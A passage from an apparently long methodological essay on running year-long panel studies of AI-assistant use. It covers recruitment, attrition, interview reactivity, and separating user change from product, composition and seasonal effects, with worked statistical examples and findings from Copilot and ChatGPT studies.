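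An outside privacy audit of the pilot identified no users. Annamalai and colleagues object that it did not cover attacks by a malicious researcher, or someone close to one, who knows the study's design and inserts conversations to expose a particular user. This criticism is reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone's privacy was violated.

Letting outsiders choose the questions makes the pilot an improvement, but they still depend on Anthropic's summaries. The pilot also can't show how any one person's use changes. Each study drew its own sample from a few weeks in April and May, and Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that the system never analyses an individual's behaviour. That rule protects users, but it also rules out comparing the same person's use over time, which is the purpose of a panel.

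Anthropic's interview programme, in which a version of Claude interviews people about AI, may be closer to a year-long study. The terms for sessions after 23 March 2026 allow Anthropic to combine someone's answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude use, and to analyse repeated interviews with the same person to see how their views change. That covers much of what the Rice team did, but Anthropic controls both the interviews and the usage data.

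Company data is the better source for studying changes across millions of users, especially if outsiders choose the questions in advance and the company has to publish the answers. To study changes within individuals, an independent team can use histories donated by a few hundred consenting participants, and others can at least partly check the results. A study could also combine the two. Participants could ask the company to calculate their monthly labels, and some of them could donate the underlying conversations so that independent researchers can test whether the labels are correct.

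## Recruiting participants, setting the length and timing the interviews

A panel of a few hundred people is small enough for researchers to talk to every member, but each conversation can change the behaviour that the log records. The results also depend heavily on who joins and who stays.

### Whom to recruit

Recruiting new users lets a team see what they try, what they drop and how soon they settle. Later changes, such as a gradual move from editing emails to asking the assistant to make decisions, show up in people who have used one for two years. A team that can recruit only one group should probably choose established users, because their donated histories can also show how they began.

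People new to AI assistants are hard to find, because someone who opens a first Claude account this week may have used ChatGPT since 2023. Recruiters need to ask about every assistant a person has tried, and they can partly check the answer against the first date in a donated chat history.

A minimum-use rule, like the one Karnam and colleagues applied, selects people who stayed. *LLMs as Oracles* used a looser minimum of more than 50 conversations. Such rules can also exclude many people. In a September 2026 survey reported in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 63.4% of 500 respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly, so a weekly-use rule would have excluded more than a third of them.

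Selecting people by when they started using the assistant avoids leaving out those who quit. A team could invite anyone who opened an account in the first half of 2025, including people who have since stopped, and count those who stopped as having zero use in every average.

Willingness to share data also affects who is in the sample. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, who donated their chat histories with users who did not. People were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single. They were less likely to donate if their use was more intense or their well-being was higher. A panel of volunteers may therefore include too few of the heaviest users, whose reliance matters most.

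The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and uses that estimate to correct the main results. The correction is most credible if some factor affects whether people join but not how they use the assistant. A new study could create such a factor by randomly offering some people $50 to join and others $100. It would also need a short questionnaire from everyone it invites, including those who decline.

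### How many people, and who leaves

If 3% of the remaining participants leave each month, a study that starts with 100 people will have 100 × 0.97¹², or 69, after a year. To finish with 100, a team has to start with 100 / 0.97¹², or about 145. If 5% leave each month, it has to start with 186.

These rates are assumptions, and real losses depend on what participants have to do. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) excluded about 36% of consenting students for not completing all seven surveys in a single course. If every student had the same independent 94% chance of completing each survey, about that share would miss at least one. Many of the excluded students may have missed only one survey, so a year-long study should analyse whatever data each person supplies instead of discarding everyone with a gap.

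*AI-Assisted Submissions* offers some evidence that people who drop out of a panel resemble those who stay. It asked 767 established ChatGPT users, who had already donated their ChatGPT records, for their task history on the research website Prolific. The earlier ChatGPT use of the 425 who supplied it differed little from that of the other 342. But all 767 had agreed to donate data once, and people who refuse to join a panel at all may be quite different.

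Researchers also have to distinguish leaving the study from giving up the assistant. People who lose interest in ChatGPT may see no point in staying in the study, and if they leave, the average for the remaining participants will not reflect their drop in use. The team can reduce this problem by paying everyone the same, however little they use the assistant, and by asking anyone who leaves for one last data export.

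A hundred participants who finish the year are enough to detect a moderate average change but too few to compare subgroups closely. Suppose the change in how many days a week each person uses an assistant has a standard deviation of two days. With 100 people, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.6 days. If they compare two halves of the panel, the average changes have to differ by about 1.1 days for the same chance of detection.

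### How long to record

A full year covers term time and holidays, the tax deadline and usually several new models. It also ends in the same season it began, so researchers can compare one February with the next. Participants should join in several groups spread over the year. Otherwise they will all reach their sixth month in the same season and with the same models.

The first weeks of logging are unusual because the logger is new to participants and the assistant may be too. A run-in period lets some of this novelty wear off. The logger records as normal during the run-in, but researchers exclude these weeks when calculating each person's baseline.

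There is little evidence on how long people react to a logger. Toth and Trifonova (2021), in *Somebody's Watching Me*, tested this with an Android app that could recover use from before it was installed by reading a file already on the phone. Among 25 people over two weeks, the average app session became shorter in the first seven days of tracking, but the number of sessions per day did not change. Toth and Trifonova consider the effects rather weak and recommend a larger sample and better control of outside influences, since a busy week at work could also shorten sessions.

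A four-week run-in would therefore be cautious for established users. It would extend the study to 13 months and, at 3% monthly dropout, raise the number of participants needed at the start from 145 to 149.

A run-in would remove part of the adoption period that new users were recruited to show. The Rice students did most of their experimenting in the first two months. Researchers should keep new users' early data and compare it with data from established users who received the logger in the same week. If both groups ask few health questions at first, the logger is a likely cause. If only the new users do, they may not have thought of asking them yet.

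### What interviews add

Suppose a log shows that a woman stopped asking for help with spreadsheets in May. She may have learned to do them herself, changed jobs, or moved the work to Copilot in her office software. The log is equally consistent with all three explanations, but only the first means she relies less on assistants.

An interviewer can ask participants about things the logs don't record. Rahmati and colleagues used interviews to explain odd logs and to find out what other devices students had. They also learned that students used email mostly for university matters and Facebook mostly for personal contact, which they could not have learned from launch counts. A chat log reveals more about purpose than a launch count does, but it still omits what the person did with the answer and what they no longer do unaided.

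### What interviews distort

Asking people about a behaviour can change it. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations for medical trials, describes these changes as small. It also reports that people walk more when they wear a step counter, particularly if they can read the count.

A usage report could have a similar effect. *LLMs as Oracles* showed 52 people an analysis of their own chat histories, including how often they asked the assistant to tell them what to think or do. Afterwards, 19 said they intended to do this less. The researchers did not check whether they did, but an intention like this in month 3 could spoil the remaining nine months of data. Participants should therefore not see their totals until the final interview.

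Asking participants questions very often may also change how they use the assistant. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), participants rated their confidence and trust after every exchange with a writing assistant. Most said the ratings did not affect them, but some found them distracting and became more self-conscious about their choices. These participants may have moved some of their work to other tools, which the study did not log.

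Repeated questions can also change people's answers while their behaviour stays the same. Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, analysed a week of data from 315 adults who wore a motion sensor and answered five phone prompts a day. One group reported how active they had been over the previous two hours, and the other over the previous five minutes.

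In the two-hour group, the fitted trend in reported activity fell by about three minutes per hour relative to the sensor's record by the fourth day, then partly recovered. The five-minute group showed no evidence of this drift. Toledo and colleagues studied physical activity for only a week, but the same problem could affect questions about AI use. A participant who reports checking fewer answers in month 6 than in month 3 may only have changed what they count as checking.

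Interviewers can reduce this risk by asking about one recent conversation instead of "the past three months". Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that participants' ability to reassess an answer depended on whether they could reconstruct the original exchange. Showing participants one old conversation helps their memory and reveals much less about their overall habits than a page of totals would.

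### How much contact is too much

The Rice group has published conflicting advice about meeting participants during a study. Rahmati and colleagues consider interviews during the study necessary. Tossell and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the Rahmati paper, advise meeting participants only before and after the logging, if possible, because any meeting in between reminds them that they are being watched.

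The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Tossell and colleagues want behaviour to be as natural as possible, while Rahmati and colleagues also want to explain it. In a study of reliance, explaining behaviour is worth some loss of naturalness, because a log alone doesn't show whether someone who stops using the assistant for a task has learned the skill or moved the task elsewhere. But neither paper compares students who attended meetings with students who did not, so the size of the loss is unknown.

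Tossell and colleagues asked participants whether being measured had changed their normal behaviour. Nobody agreed that it had, and 89% strongly disagreed. In answer to an open question, 86% reported no change. Another 8% said their behaviour had changed at first but soon returned to normal, and 8% named specific effects, such as a change in which apps they downloaded.

Participants' own reports are weak evidence that logging had no effect. People can report only the changes they notice, and they may not want to tell researchers that they spoiled the data. *Passive Sensing of Preteens' Smartphone Use* (Wade, Ortigara and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research that found that young people used their phones differently while being monitored, though it adds that these differences may matter little in practice.

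The Rice students' answers may also be a poor guide to how people react to having their chats logged, because the students' logger didn't collect the text of their messages. If 8% of a chat panel held back one kind of question, total use would barely change, but questions about debt or abortion could almost disappear from those people's records.

The team should therefore test for reactivity in participants' actual behaviour. Donated histories allow the same before-and-after comparison that Toth and Trifonova made, but over months instead of days. It measures the combined effect of joining, being logged and having the first interview. To measure the effect of later interviews, the team needs a randomly chosen group that does not have them.

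### A schedule

| Interview | Who takes part | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, before logging starts | Everyone | Records habits, other tools and expectations before the study can affect them |
| Month 3 | Two thirds of the panel | New users have finished most of their early experimenting and can still remember it |
| Month 6 | The same two thirds | Falls in a different season and leaves no more than six months between interviews |
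| After a sharp change in the log | The same two thirds, at most twice each | Asks for an explanation while the person still remembers |
| Month 12 | Everyone | Falls in the same season as the baseline, and questions can no longer affect the log |

The other third have interviews only at the start and end. If use changes differently in the two groups, the extra interviews are the likely cause, because participants were assigned to the groups at random. With 100 finishers and the same standard deviation of two days, this comparison would usually detect a difference of about 1.2 active days a week. An even split would lower that only to 1.1, and fewer people would have the extra interviews.

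The comparison can rule out a large effect but will probably miss a small one. The study would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.4 days, a third as large. Researchers should report the range of effects consistent with the data and not conclude from a non-significant result that interviewing is harmless.

The rule for triggering an interview should be strict. If a program checks every participant weekly and wrongly flags one ordinary week in a hundred, a panel of 100 will produce about 52 false alarms a year. Requiring a change to last four weeks would remove many of them, along with most changes caused by exams and holidays. The team should also interview a few people whose use has not changed, without telling the interviewer who they are, because people can usually think of a reason for a change if someone suggests there was one.

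The timing of a call can also reveal that the team noticed a particular conversation, for example if an interviewer calls a man two days after he first asks the assistant about divorce. The team should wait a random one to three weeks before calling, and the interviewer should start with general questions and not mention the topic unless the participant does.

Long and colleagues describe a trade-off between checking in often and limiting the burden on participants. Under this schedule, each participant has at most six 45-minute interviews in a year, for a maximum of four and a half hours.

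### What to ask

Questions about specific events work better than asking people whether they rely on the assistant, which invites them to defend themselves. Before showing people their data, the *LLMs as Oracles* researchers asked only about the benefits of AI and never suggested possible harms, so that participants would not adjust their answers to look good. An interviewer could ask:

- Here is a conversation from last week. What did you do after it?
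- Did you use anything else for that task, or ask anyone?
- What has changed at work or at home since we last spoke?
- Which tasks do you now give to an assistant that you did yourself six months ago?
- When did you last do one of them without help, and how did it go?
- If every assistant stopped working tomorrow, what would you put off?
- Was there anything you didn't ask, or asked somewhere else, because of this study?

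The last question belongs only in the final interview, since it reminds people that they could hide things.

### Comparing answers with the log

Interviewers don't need to spend much time asking how often people use an assistant, because the log records this and people seem to estimate it fairly well. In a master's thesis, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Sessions per day and minutes per session were similar in the two sources, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs showed.

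The answers were much less accurate about how people used ChatGPT. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey than in the logs, and one-line prompts were 42 points less common. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. People may remember a careful opening request and forget the short follow-ups. But Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own logs, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two groups.

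*LLMs as Oracles* did make the comparison person by person. Participants ranked eight roles an assistant can play, such as making a decision for the user or laying out the considerations without deciding. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing would have produced about six or seven correct answers, so participants knew only a little about their habits.

The errors were also systematic. Across the group, people ranked decision-making third, but it came first in their logs. They ranked laying out considerations second, but it came second to last in the logs. People apparently think of the assistant as helping them weigh a choice, although they more often ask it to make the choice for them.

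Part of the mismatch may come from the labels, because a participant and a classifier can label the same question differently. For example, "what should I do this evening?" could be labeled as a request for a decision or for ideas. After seeing the analysis, 92% agreed that it was accurate, but people tend to accept plausible descriptions of themselves, so their agreement doesn't prove that it was.

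A year-long study could repeat the ranking at each scheduled interview and compare it with the previous month's log. If decision requests rise in someone's log while their ranking stays the same, they may be relying on the assistant more without noticing. The interviewer can then ask about one of those decisions without revealing the count.

### Four days without an assistant

Some reliance shows only when the assistant is gone. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to stop using language models for four consecutive working days. They recruited 11 people, mostly students and young professionals, and excluded one who did not follow the rules. The study ran as follows:

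1. A questionnaire on dependence selected people who relied on language models for practical tasks.
2. Participants stopped using the models voluntarily. Those who found this hard could install browser extensions that blocked access.
3. Whenever they felt the urge to use a model, they opened a web diary and described the situation and their feelings. They had to make at least five entries a day.
4. They wrote a reflection each evening and had an interview of about an hour afterwards.

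Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without help. Some worked overtime, and others postponed or dropped tasks. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several found ordinary web searches surprisingly tiring and hesitated to ask colleagues because they did not want to be a burden. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Participants also reported benefits, including a clearer understanding of their work and a stronger sense that it was their own.

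These are signs of reliance that a log of normal use would miss, but the study cannot show how common they are because Oh and colleagues chose people for their dependence and had no comparison group. A four-day study may also measure the inconvenience of a sudden change more than a lost skill. The 200 diary entries are exactly the required minimum, so the count is weak evidence too.

The most reliant people may also avoid a withdrawal study. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A study that lets people choose a convenient week will miss some of the dependence it is meant to measure.

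A year-long study could add a week without the assistant after the month 12 interview, when it can no longer disturb the main record. The study should invite light users as well as heavy ones, assign each person's week at random, and let anyone refuse or stop. Participants would first list the week's tasks and predict how long each would take without the assistant, so that researchers could compare their predictions with the actual times. Logging would continue for another week to capture any postponed work, which would appear as a burst of requests. One participant in the Korean study said at the end that she had been putting things off and could now start on them.

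Accidental outages let a team run a version of the same test with less work. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT unavailable to many users. The team can write three questions in advance and send them to the interviewees the day after such a failure, asking what they had planned to do with the assistant, what they did instead and what they left undone. Logs from several assistants would show who switched to another one.

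## Separating change in people from change in the product or the user base

Suppose emotional topics rise from 10% of conversations with an AI assistant in January to 20% in December. People may have begun to confide in the assistant, but the share could also rise because different people joined, light users left, the company changed the product, or people have more to confide in December. Several of these can happen at once.

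Even if people did change, the average doesn't show how many. It reaches 20% if every user moves from 10% to 20%, and also if half stay at 10% and half move to 30%.

### Newcomers and quitters

Suppose that 1,000 users hold 10% of their conversations on emotional topics all year, and then 1,000 newcomers join who hold 30% of theirs on those topics. If everyone uses the assistant equally, the emotional share of all conversations doubles to 20%, although nobody has changed. If the newcomers have half as many conversations as the others, it rises to (10 + 0.5 × 30) / 1.5, or 16.7%. Something like this happened with Copilot, where Hicke and Tomlinson found population trends about three times as large as the changes within individuals.

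A change in the user base can even reverse a trend. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, analysed Reddit comments. Between 2008 and 2014 the average comment became about 14% shorter, even though comments by people who had joined in 2008 became 16% longer and every later group's comments also grew between its first year and 2014. The overall average fell because later joiners wrote shorter comments and were far more numerous.

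Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) recommends routinely checking for it by splitting the data into subgroups. For an assistant, the most useful split is usually by the date users started, with a separate line for each group. In the example above, this split would give two flat lines, one at 10% and one at 30%.

Average use per person can rise because light users leave, even if everyone who stays keeps the same habits. Suppose 40 heavy users have 20 chats a week each and 60 light users have two each, for an average of 9.2. If half the light users quit, the average rises by a third to 12.3, while the total number of chats falls from 920 to 860.

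Barbosa and colleagues found this pattern on Reddit as well. The longer people had been on the site, the more they posted on average, mostly because those who stayed for years had posted more than the others from the beginning. When the researchers split users by how long they eventually stayed, the apparent growth in activity largely disappeared.

Counting quitters as zero solves the problem for volume, and the average for the original 100 people falls from 9.2 chats to 8.6. It doesn't work for the share of chats that are emotional, because someone with no chats has no such share. Researchers can instead compare the people who remain with their own earlier figures. The 70 remaining users in the example also averaged 12.3 chats in January, so their average use hasn't changed. This comparison excludes the people who left, whose habits may have changed before they quit.

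### Updates and seasons

An update that makes an assistant propose next steps more often can look like a change in its users. If a user always accepts 40% of proposals, and the share of replies containing a proposal rises from 20% to 60%, the user will follow a suggestion after 24% of replies instead of 8%. This could explain part of the change in InVivoGPT, where the share of conversations in which people followed a suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mostly after the release of GPT-4o.

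Seasonal effects are easy to mistake for drift in a study shorter than a year. If health questions make up 10% of conversations every July and 14% every January, a study that runs from July to January will show a 40% rise that disappears by the following July.

Real data usually mix these causes. In the March report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared conversations on Claude's website in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to winter breaks in some countries and notes that a rise in sign-ups brought in more casual users. The February sample also came from the week Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the fall doesn't show that students changed their habits.

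Over the same three months, the share of personal use rose from 35% to 42%. If coursework had shrunk and everything else had stayed the same, that share would have risen to 38%, so only the other four points need an explanation.

Logging a second autumn is the direct way to check for seasonal effects. If coursework returns to 19% the following November, the drop over the winter was probably seasonal. A study that can't run that long may be able to use donated histories from the previous year.

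### Three clocks that cannot all be separated

Following the same people removes the effect of newcomers. It doesn't separate the effect of their growing experience from the effect of everything that happens in the world and to the product. A simple model makes the problem visible:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + f(t − cᵢ) + g(t) + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the behaviour of person i in month t, such as the percentage of their conversations that are about health. The person effect aᵢ covers whatever is stable about them, and cᵢ is the month they started. The function f gives the effect of time since first use (tenure), and g gives the effect of the calendar, including seasons, news and product updates. The last term, eᵢₜ, is random variation.

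The difficulty is that start date, tenure and calendar date are three clocks, but any two of them determine the third. Someone who started in March and has seven months of experience must be in October. Suppose people who started in January ask about health in 4% of their conversations that month, 8% in May and 12% in September. People who started in May ask about it in 6% of their conversations in May and 10% in September. At least three explanations fit these figures exactly:

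| Explanation | Added by each month of experience | Added by each calendar month | Underlying level in January: January starters / May starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience changes people | 1 point | 0 | 4% / 6% |
| The product or the world changes | 0 | 1 point | 4% / 2% |
| Both do | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 4% / 4% |

More participants would not help, because the explanations predict the same figures for everyone. In general, one can add any amount k per month to the effect of experience, subtract k per month from the effect of the calendar, and adjust each person's stable level by k times their start month. The three changes cancel out:

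k(t − cᵢ) − kt + kcᵢ = 0

Sociologists have argued for decades about the same problem in separating the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, stress that neither a panel nor a comparison on a single date solves it. For users of an AI assistant, a panel measures the combined steady effects of experience and calendar time. Comparing long-standing and new users on one date mixes the effect of experience with differences between early and late starters.

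Anthropic's March report compared newer and longer-standing users at a single date. Conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the purpose and the country. The report suggests that people may learn by doing, but also that early adopters may be more technical and that disappointed users may have left.

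The adjustments don't remove these alternatives, because they account for differences between conversations more than differences between people. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 80%. If the less successful half stop using the assistant within six months, long-standing users will succeed 80% of the time and newcomers 70%, even if nobody learns anything.

Fosse and Winship explain that in the standard model, which adds the effects of start group, calendar date and experience, only the steady slopes are ambiguous. Bends and jumps can be identified without an assumption about those slopes. For example, a jump that appears in every start group in the same week of August is a calendar effect, while a levelling off in each group's third month, whatever the date, is an effect of experience.

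To estimate the slopes, researchers have to make an assumption and state it. If people who started in January and people who started in May were equally inclined to ask about health, only the last row of the table is possible. Researchers could justify this assumption by randomly assigning half of a group of new users to get a free account in January and the other half to get one in May. But it would be hard to find people who will wait four months without opening an account elsewhere.

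Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. If researchers assume that calendar changes did not reduce health questions and that later starters were at least as inclined to ask them as earlier starters, the effect of experience lies between 0.5 and 1 point a month. This range is less precise than a single figure, but readers can see which assumptions it depends on.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) explains that, in some studies, a group that never receives the treatment can also make it possible to separate these changes. This helps little with chat logs, because people who have never used an assistant have no conversations to compare. It could help with outcomes measured outside the log, such as how well people write or check facts unaided.

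### Time in the study as a fourth clock

Time since joining the study is another variable that can affect behaviour, because people may act differently when they know they are being observed (reactivity). *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (Okubo, 2026) analyses this effect in surveys, and the same arithmetic applies to logged behaviour. Recruiting groups at different times doesn't isolate the part of the effect that changes at a constant rate, again because time in the study equals the calendar date minus the joining date.

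Spacing the groups' start dates evenly adds to the ambiguity. If groups join in months 1, 4, 7 and 10, researchers can't tell a three-month cycle in people's reaction to the study from a three-month cycle in the calendar, such as quarterly reports at work. If each group stays for a year, moving the last group's start to month 11 removes this extra ambiguity. Uneven spacing takes no extra effort, so a team should use it.

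To estimate the steady part, researchers could assume that people stop reacting to the study after, say, two months. Okubo notes that group averages can't confirm this assumption, because a reaction that keeps growing at a constant rate looks the same in them as no reaction. Donated histories are a better check.

### Why an assistant is harder to study than an iPhone

The students in the Rice study kept the same model of phone all year, and much of what changed was their own choice of apps and websites. But websites also changed, so Rahmati and colleagues had to work out whether students were moving to simpler pages or the pages themselves had become simpler. At the end of the study, they analysed all the visited sites on a single day to hold the sites' design fixed. The typical page visited in the last three months had 19% fewer images than the typical page visited in the first three, a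 difference that therefore came from the students' choices.

An AI company can change everyone's assistant overnight, including its model, what it remembers and how warmly it writes. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT too flattering. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 27% of posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the removal of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations.

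People also respond to such changes, so their behavior and the product change together. If an update makes the assistant warmer, a user may write to it more personally, and the assistant then has more personal material in memory to bring up next time. Because of memory, comparing users on the same date also no longer holds the product fixed. The assistant of someone who has used it for two years may have stored far more about them than a newcomer's has.

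Researchers can partly separate change in people from change in the product by randomly assigning people to different versions of it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this with image generators, including OpenAI's older DALL-E 2 and newer DALL-E 3. They asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to the model, with at least ten attempts each. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies and wrote descriptions that were 24% longer than people with DALL-E 2 did.

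The researchers then ran the descriptions written for the old model through the new one. If Q is the quality of the copies, the total gain splits into two parts:

Gain from the model = Q(new model, old descriptions) − Q(old model, old descriptions)

Gain from adaptation = Q(new model, new descriptions) − Q(new model, old descriptions)

The new model and people's adaptation to it each accounted for about half of the improvement. The longer descriptions gave no clear benefit on the old model, which suggests that people had adapted to what the new one could do. The estimate for adaptation was fairly imprecise (p = 0.024), so the split may not be even. Also, nobody in the experiment switched models, and people with two years of habits may adapt more slowly than people using a model for the first time.

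A year-long study could use this method by sending January's questions to October's model. If the new model's replies to the same questions include suggested next steps three times as often, the product probably accounts for much of any rise in the number of suggestions people follow. The test works best for opening questions, because later messages in a conversation depend on the model's earlier answers. Participants would have to agree to the test, since it sends their private text to a company again.

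### Looking for jumps at release dates

Researchers who know when a product changed can check whether behaviour changed at the same time. The usual method is an interrupted time series. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), which applies it to the programming forum Stack Overflow around the release of ChatGPT, describes three components: the trend before the event, the immediate change and the trend afterwards. For a single group, the model is

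yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Postₜ + β₃TimeAfterₜ

Postₜ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and TimeAfterₜ counts the weeks since. Suppose the share of emotional topics is rising by 0.1 percentage points a week and has reached 12% when a new model is released. The share jumps to 14% and then rises by 0.3 points a week, so the jump, β₂, is 2 points and the change in slope, β₃, is 0.2 points a week. Ten weeks after the release, the share is 17%, compared with 13% under the old trend.

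The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the time. The second assumption is doubtful for AI products because companies release so many changes. Dai and colleagues applied a simplified version of the method to 137,154 posts and found that posts about emotional support and attachment began to rise more steeply at the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. They note that OpenAI had introduced memory in April, and they do not claim to have proved a cause.

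Their statistical model also allowed a trend to bend only on the dates of twelve major releases. If memory had caused the change in April, the model might well have placed the bend at GPT-4o's release a few weeks later. The posts came from 89,346 accounts, an average of about one and a half each, so newcomers to the forum could explain part of the rise.

The result should not depend on how many weeks the researchers include. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions around six releases, repeated its analysis with shorter periods before and after each release. The changes in topics correlated with the original results at 0.89 or more for every release when the periods were 80% as long, and at 0.73 or more when they were 60% as long. The main patterns therefore held, though some details changed.

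Following the same people through a release gives stronger evidence than comparing averages. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 1,712 people who trained for rated competitions and were active both before and after ChatGPT's release. It compared each person with their own past and found that established practitioners did not change how they practised. But the sample excluded anyone who quit around the time of the release, and the release date is not when each person began using ChatGPT.

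### Comparing people with and without a feature

Companies often release a feature to some users before others, so the two groups can be compared. Suppose the share of decisions that people hand over to the assistant rises from 10% to 18% among those who receive a new memory feature and from 10% to 13% among those still waiting for it. The three-point rise in the second group reflects the season, the news and other updates. Subtracting it from the first group's eight-point rise leaves five points attributable to the feature.

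The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new feature. Paying subscribers often get features first, and their use may already have been growing faster, so researchers should check whether the two groups' use was changing at the same rate before the release. A company could remove most of the doubt by randomly choosing which users get the feature later.

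Staged releases can also make it unclear when a product changed. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a writing feature that the platform tested for about six months before its full launch. The researchers did not know how the test version differed from the final one, so they used the start of testing as the date of the change. For ChatGPT, donated files can give a more accurate date for each person, because the files Karnam and colleagues collected record which model was used.

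### When the cause matters

The cause of a change in use matters for deciding who is responsible for it. If people hand over more decisions because the assistant began proposing them, advising users to be more careful won't address the cause, and the company should look at the assistant's design. If the rise comes from new users, long-standing users may need no help. The cause also affects how long the change will last, since a company can withdraw an update, but a habit people have formed over a year may outlast the update.

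Why use changed matters much less for deciding whether an old test still describes how people use the assistant now. If 10% of a test's conversations were emotional and the real share is now 20%, the test gives them half the weight it should. This is true whether people changed, newcomers arrived or the company altered the model. Knowing the cause is mainly useful for deciding whom to recruit for the next test.

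### A checklist for published claims of drift

A claim that fails some of these checks may still be true, but the reader should accept only a less specific version of it, such as "use changed" instead of "people changed".

1. **Does every point on the chart describe the same people?** If not, look for separate lines by start date.
2. **What happened to those who stopped?** An average of remaining users can rise while total use falls.
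3. **Is the figure a count or a share?** A share can rise because something else fell.
4. **Do the first and last measurements fall in the same season?** If not, look for figures from an earlier year.
5. **What did the company change in between?** The chart should mark new models, memory features and changes of tone, with the dates on which people actually received them.
6. **Did anyone go without the change?** A comparison group shows what would probably have happened anyway.
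7. **Did the measurement stay the same?** A new classifier can create a trend by itself.
8. **Could joining the study have caused the change?** Behaviour from before people joined is the best check.
9. **What assumption separates experience from the calendar?** If the authors name none, they have probably made one without noticing.
10. **Does the result survive other reasonable choices?** It should not depend on one particular starting month or one width of window around a release.

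## What long records show about drift so far

Two large studies follow individual users of an AI assistant for months or years, and their results seem to conflict. Copilot users barely changed how they used it over six months in 2024, and the range of tasks they used it for narrowed. People who donated up to three years of ChatGPT history used it for a wider range of topics over time, including more personal ones. Part of the difference comes from which users the studies followed and how they divided up time. The rest may reflect a real difference in how people's use changed, because the products were different and ChatGPT changed a lot in 2024 and 2025.

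### Copilot: large changes overall, small ones in individuals

Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples from Copilot conversations between April and September 2024. To study overall use, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day. To follow individuals, they collected all 812,650 conversations by 11,905 people. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample of people would have contained few regular users. They therefore chose about 250 people who had been active on one day, about 250 active on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more.

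Overall use of Copilot changed quickly. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Requests to write or edit something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and more complex research requests, such as comparing several options, rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. By the end, users' sentences were about 1.5 times as long as on the first day. From these figures alone, one might conclude that people were learning to give Copilot harder work.

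The records of individual users show much less learning. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. Sentences grew by 6–10%, and the share of completed tasks rose by 2% at most. Across Copilot as a whole, the changes between the first and last quarters of the six months were about three times as large. Conversations became longer overall but shorter for moderately active users.

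New users explain most of the gap. The researchers looked at people who were active on only one to four days, and so had little time to learn from Copilot, and grouped them by when they started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the overall trend. This is good evidence of a composition effect, although some newcomers may have picked up their habits from ChatGPT, and Copilot's log doesn't record ChatGPT use.

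Heavy users also differed from light users from their first conversations, and these differences were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. For example, programming made up 5.1% of conversations among people active on up to ten days and 8.9% among those active on 26 days or more. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore can't be attributed to practice.

The clearest change within individuals was a narrower range of uses. The classifier sorted conversations into nine kinds of task and thirty subject areas, and in every activity group, people used roughly 10–30% fewer of these in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. They apparently tried several uses and kept the ones that worked, much as the Rice students removed most of the apps they installed. But when Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, light and moderately active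 users widened their range, and the most active users showed no significant change. The Copilot data are better evidence because WildChat identifies people only by internet address, but the disagreement means narrowing may not be a general rule.

The Copilot analysis also covers only the beginning of people's use. It includes at most each person's first 50 active days and stops on 30 September, so anyone who started in August has no more than two months of data.

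Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. If half of all users raise their share of health questions from 5% to 10% and the other half lower theirs from 10% to 5%, the average stays at 7.5%. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this limit. Their results make a strong drift shared across users unlikely during those months, but many individuals could still have changed a lot.

### Wording settles quickly, but new requests keep coming

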